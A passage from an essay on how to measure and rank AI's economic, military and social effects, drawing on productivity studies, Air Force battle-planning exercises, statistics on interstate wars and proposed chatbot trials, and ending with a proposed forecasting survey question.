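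Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) looked for effects of chatbots on pay and hours. They linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to employers' records, and could rule out an effect larger than 1% up to 2024. That precision makes the null result more informative, though it covers only the first two years of chatbots.

Gains at individual firms don't add up to a national total, because a hotel that uses AI may take guests from the one next door. The Kansas City Fed (2026) found that industries with more AI had faster productivity growth between late 2023 and mid-2025, but adoption explained less than 3% of the variation in how much industries added to the national pick-up.

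Economic statistics will miss some of AI's output. When a free chatbot helps someone fix a boiler, GDP falls by the plumber's fee, but the household is better off. Economists can estimate this value by offering people money to give up a service for a month, as Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues did for search engines and social media. Without such estimates, weak growth figures alone shouldn't lead us to reject the view that AI's economic effects will matter most.

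### Armies with and without AI

Armed forces can run experiments that economists can't. In a US Air Force exercise called DASH 3, people and software drew up plans for air battles. According to the Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were workable. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best system's plans were workable.

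That comparison is between the best machine and ordinary human performance, and no enemy was trying to disrupt the plans. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that some of the fast AI plans in these tests would not have worked, and that developers had only about two weeks to write the code, too little time for a system meant for real use.

Experiments can also show whether officers use a machine's advice well. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 236 West Point cadets identified targets in an imaginary operation with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. If the advice is otherwise the same, any difference in their decisions comes from knowing whether a human or an algorithm gave it.

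A better test would be a field trial in which an army gives AI guidance to a random half of its drone crews and spends the same amount on additional standard drones for the other half. The army should keep counting hits for at least six months, since the enemy will look for a countermeasure. The main obstacle is secrecy, because armies advertise successes and classify failures, so outsiders see better results than armies actually get.

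The best evidence on whether AI changes the balance of power would come from how states bargain. Researchers already have lists of disputes between states going back to 1816. They could use wealth, troops, allies and nuclear weapons to predict which state backs down, then check whether including a lead in AI improves the prediction.

AI's military effect is hard to isolate because the countries ahead in AI tend to be ahead in everything else. The United States has used AI to speed up targeting in its war against Iran, as *What is Human in Judgment?* notes, but it would have had the stronger air force anyway. It would be more useful to study pairs of states where one gains or loses access to advanced AI, for example because of export controls on chips, while little else changes. Even then, a government that expects to lose a dispute may give way before it starts, so researchers would also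 have to look for quieter concessions, such as allowing a military base or agreeing not to buy a weapon.

### Why a long peace would prove little

Judging by the record of past wars, the absence of a war between great powers by 2050 would be weak evidence that AI's military effects were small.

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that the relative quiet after the Second World War could easily have come about by luck, with the underlying risk unchanged. In 62% of his simulations, a constant risk produced at least as long a period with as few large wars. He calculates that the pattern would have to last about another hundred years to count as strong evidence of change. The University of Colorado Boulder (2018) gives 100 to 140 years for an earlier version of the analysis.

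Clauset puts the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War at 43% per century. At that rate, the chance of no such war between 2026 and 2050 is 87%. If AI doubled the risk, the chance would still be 76%. Someone who was initially 50% confident that AI had doubled the risk should therefore still be 47% confident after 24 years without such a war, and about 40% confident if there were none by 2100.

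We also can't judge from a quiet period how bad the next war could be. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) examines 565 conflicts spanning two thousand years. Those with at least 5 million casualties were on average about 93 years apart. The paper estimates that the true average death toll is at least 1.5 times the recorded average, because the worst wars are so rare that a limited record will probably miss them.

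Wars may be even less regular than they would be if the risk were the same every year. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* finds that the gaps between interstate conflicts from 1816 to 2014 follow a power law, which makes very long gaps more common than a constant risk would.

There have been few large wars, so these tests are weak, and the risk of war may still have fallen. Clauset accepts that there is real evidence for causes of peace such as trade and alliances. A forecaster can believe the risk is lower because of those causes, but the number of years without a large war adds very little evidence for it.

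A large military effect could even produce peace. If one state's AI made resistance hopeless, its rivals might give in without fighting. Or better surveillance might make surprise attacks impossible, which would be a large benefit. So it makes more sense to watch what happens short of war: false alarms, the time leaders have to respond to them, and changes in nuclear forces. Governments hide much of this. The Soviet false alarm of 1983, when a satellite system reported American missiles that didn't exist, became widely known only in the 1990s.

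### Long trials and staggered launches

For social effects, the obvious next step is a trial that lasts at least a year. Researchers could give a random half of the participants a companion chatbot and record how much time everyone spends with other people. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.1 standard deviations, the trial would need about 3,100 people, and for a change of 0.05 it would need about 12,500, before allowing for dropouts.

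Researchers will struggle to keep the comparison group away from AI, which is now part of search engines and phones, so such a trial would compare heavy use with light use. To detect changes that happen only when a whole group of friends uses chatbots, they could randomise by school, giving some schools a chatbot a year before the others.

Surveys cover longer periods. The American Time Use Survey has asked people since 2003 to describe the previous day, including who was with them. Researchers can compare 20-year-olds in 2035 with 20-year-olds in 2015 to see whether the trend in time spent with others has changed. But phones, rents and a pandemic also affected how people spent their time in those years, so researchers couldn't tell from the trend alone whether AI or something else caused a change.

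Staggered launches would be the best way to tell them apart, as they were for Facebook. There have been a few accidental experiments. Italy's data-protection authority got ChatGPT blocked there in 2023, but only for about four weeks, which is too short to affect many friendships. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s is more promising, because users gain access as soon as they turn 18. Researchers could compare people just below and just above the age limit, though some teenagers will lie about their age or switch to another chatbot. Companies could provide much better evidence by launching new companion features in randomly chosen towns first and letting outsiders study the results.

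Tests of the chatbots themselves could help explain what such studies find. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' simulated conversations last only six turns, but researchers can run them on every new model. Human experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, so its scores are good enough for a first look. If an update made a chatbot encourage more dependence, and its users then saw less of their friends, the timing would be some evidence that the update contributed.

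### What to believe in the meantime

The evidence will arrive at very different times. Studies of firms and military exercises already come out every few months, and a year-long chatbot trial that began in 2027 could have results by 2029. National accounts with a separate line for AI should follow in the early 2030s. A child who was five when ChatGPT became popular in 2023 will be 25 in 2043, so good evidence about adults who grew up with chatbots is about two decades away. We may not learn anything reliable from the frequency of great wars this century.

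Even the economic evidence is slow to become clear. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that the United States has entered a period of high productivity growth. At the end of 2025, that probability was 57% based on output per hour and 21% based on total factor productivity. When the model used only data through 1997, its estimates were similarly uncertain about the computer boom, which had already begun.

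Weak productivity figures should lower a forecaster's confidence in an AI boom only a little now, and more if they persist. As an invented example, suppose someone gives even odds that AI will cause a productivity boom by 2040. They think weak figures at this stage are 80% likely if a boom is coming and 95% likely if it isn't, so the probability of a boom falls only to 46%. If productivity is still weak in 2035, which they think is 30% likely if a boom is coming and 90% likely if it isn't, the probability falls further, to 22%.

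Experts disagree mostly about the consequences of very capable AI, so what people do with a model should influence the ranking more than its benchmark results. If AI matches Karger and colleagues' description of rapid progress by 2030, economic growth in the early 2030s will test the competing forecasts. Growth still at 3% would count against forecasts of an explosion, and growth of 10% would count against the forecasts of nearly all the economists.

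Forecasters also risk paying the most attention to whichever effects produce the most data. Someone who updates on every quarterly release will keep revising their opinion of the economic effects but not of the military and social ones. A sensible forecaster would keep wide ranges for war and social change, and would not treat four-week trials or a few peaceful years as evidence that either effect is small.

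### A survey question that asks for the ranking

Forecasters could at least say directly how they rank the three, which would be better than inferring it from questions about something else. A survey could ask:

We compare people's lives from 2022 to 2100 in two worlds that are identical until the end of 2021. In one, AI develops as it has so far and as a forecaster expects it to in future. In the other, AI never becomes more capable than it was in 2021. We measure each difference in points of life satisfaction, from 0 to 10, for each person and each year, and count a death as the loss of all the points that person would otherwise have had. We add gains and losses together as sizes, so that they don't cancel out. Each gain or loss counts once, under the heading that describes the outcome, whatever caused it. The forecaster then divides 100 points among economic, military, social and all other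 effects, according to how large they expect each to be on average across all possible futures, including unlikely ones.

The survey would need to define its headings, and it should give longer life through medicine and loss of control to AI as examples of "everything else". Respondents could then say whether they expect each effect to be good or bad overall.

Two follow-up questions would show where disagreements come from. One would repeat the question for the period to 2040. The other would keep the end date of 2100 but ask only about the future the respondent thinks most likely. Someone who gives military effects 60 points on average but only 5 in the most likely future is worried about a rare disaster, and more data on drones probably won't change their answer.

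The survey should ask respondents for their own views, because asking them to predict a panel's decision caused the confusion in LEAP. Researchers could also go back to participants whose answers contradict each other, as Karger and colleagues did.

People can dispute life satisfaction as a measure, especially if they care about autonomy. A random half of the respondents could instead judge how much each effect changes what people are able to do with their lives. If the two halves ranked the effects differently, better forecasts alone wouldn't make the rankings agree.
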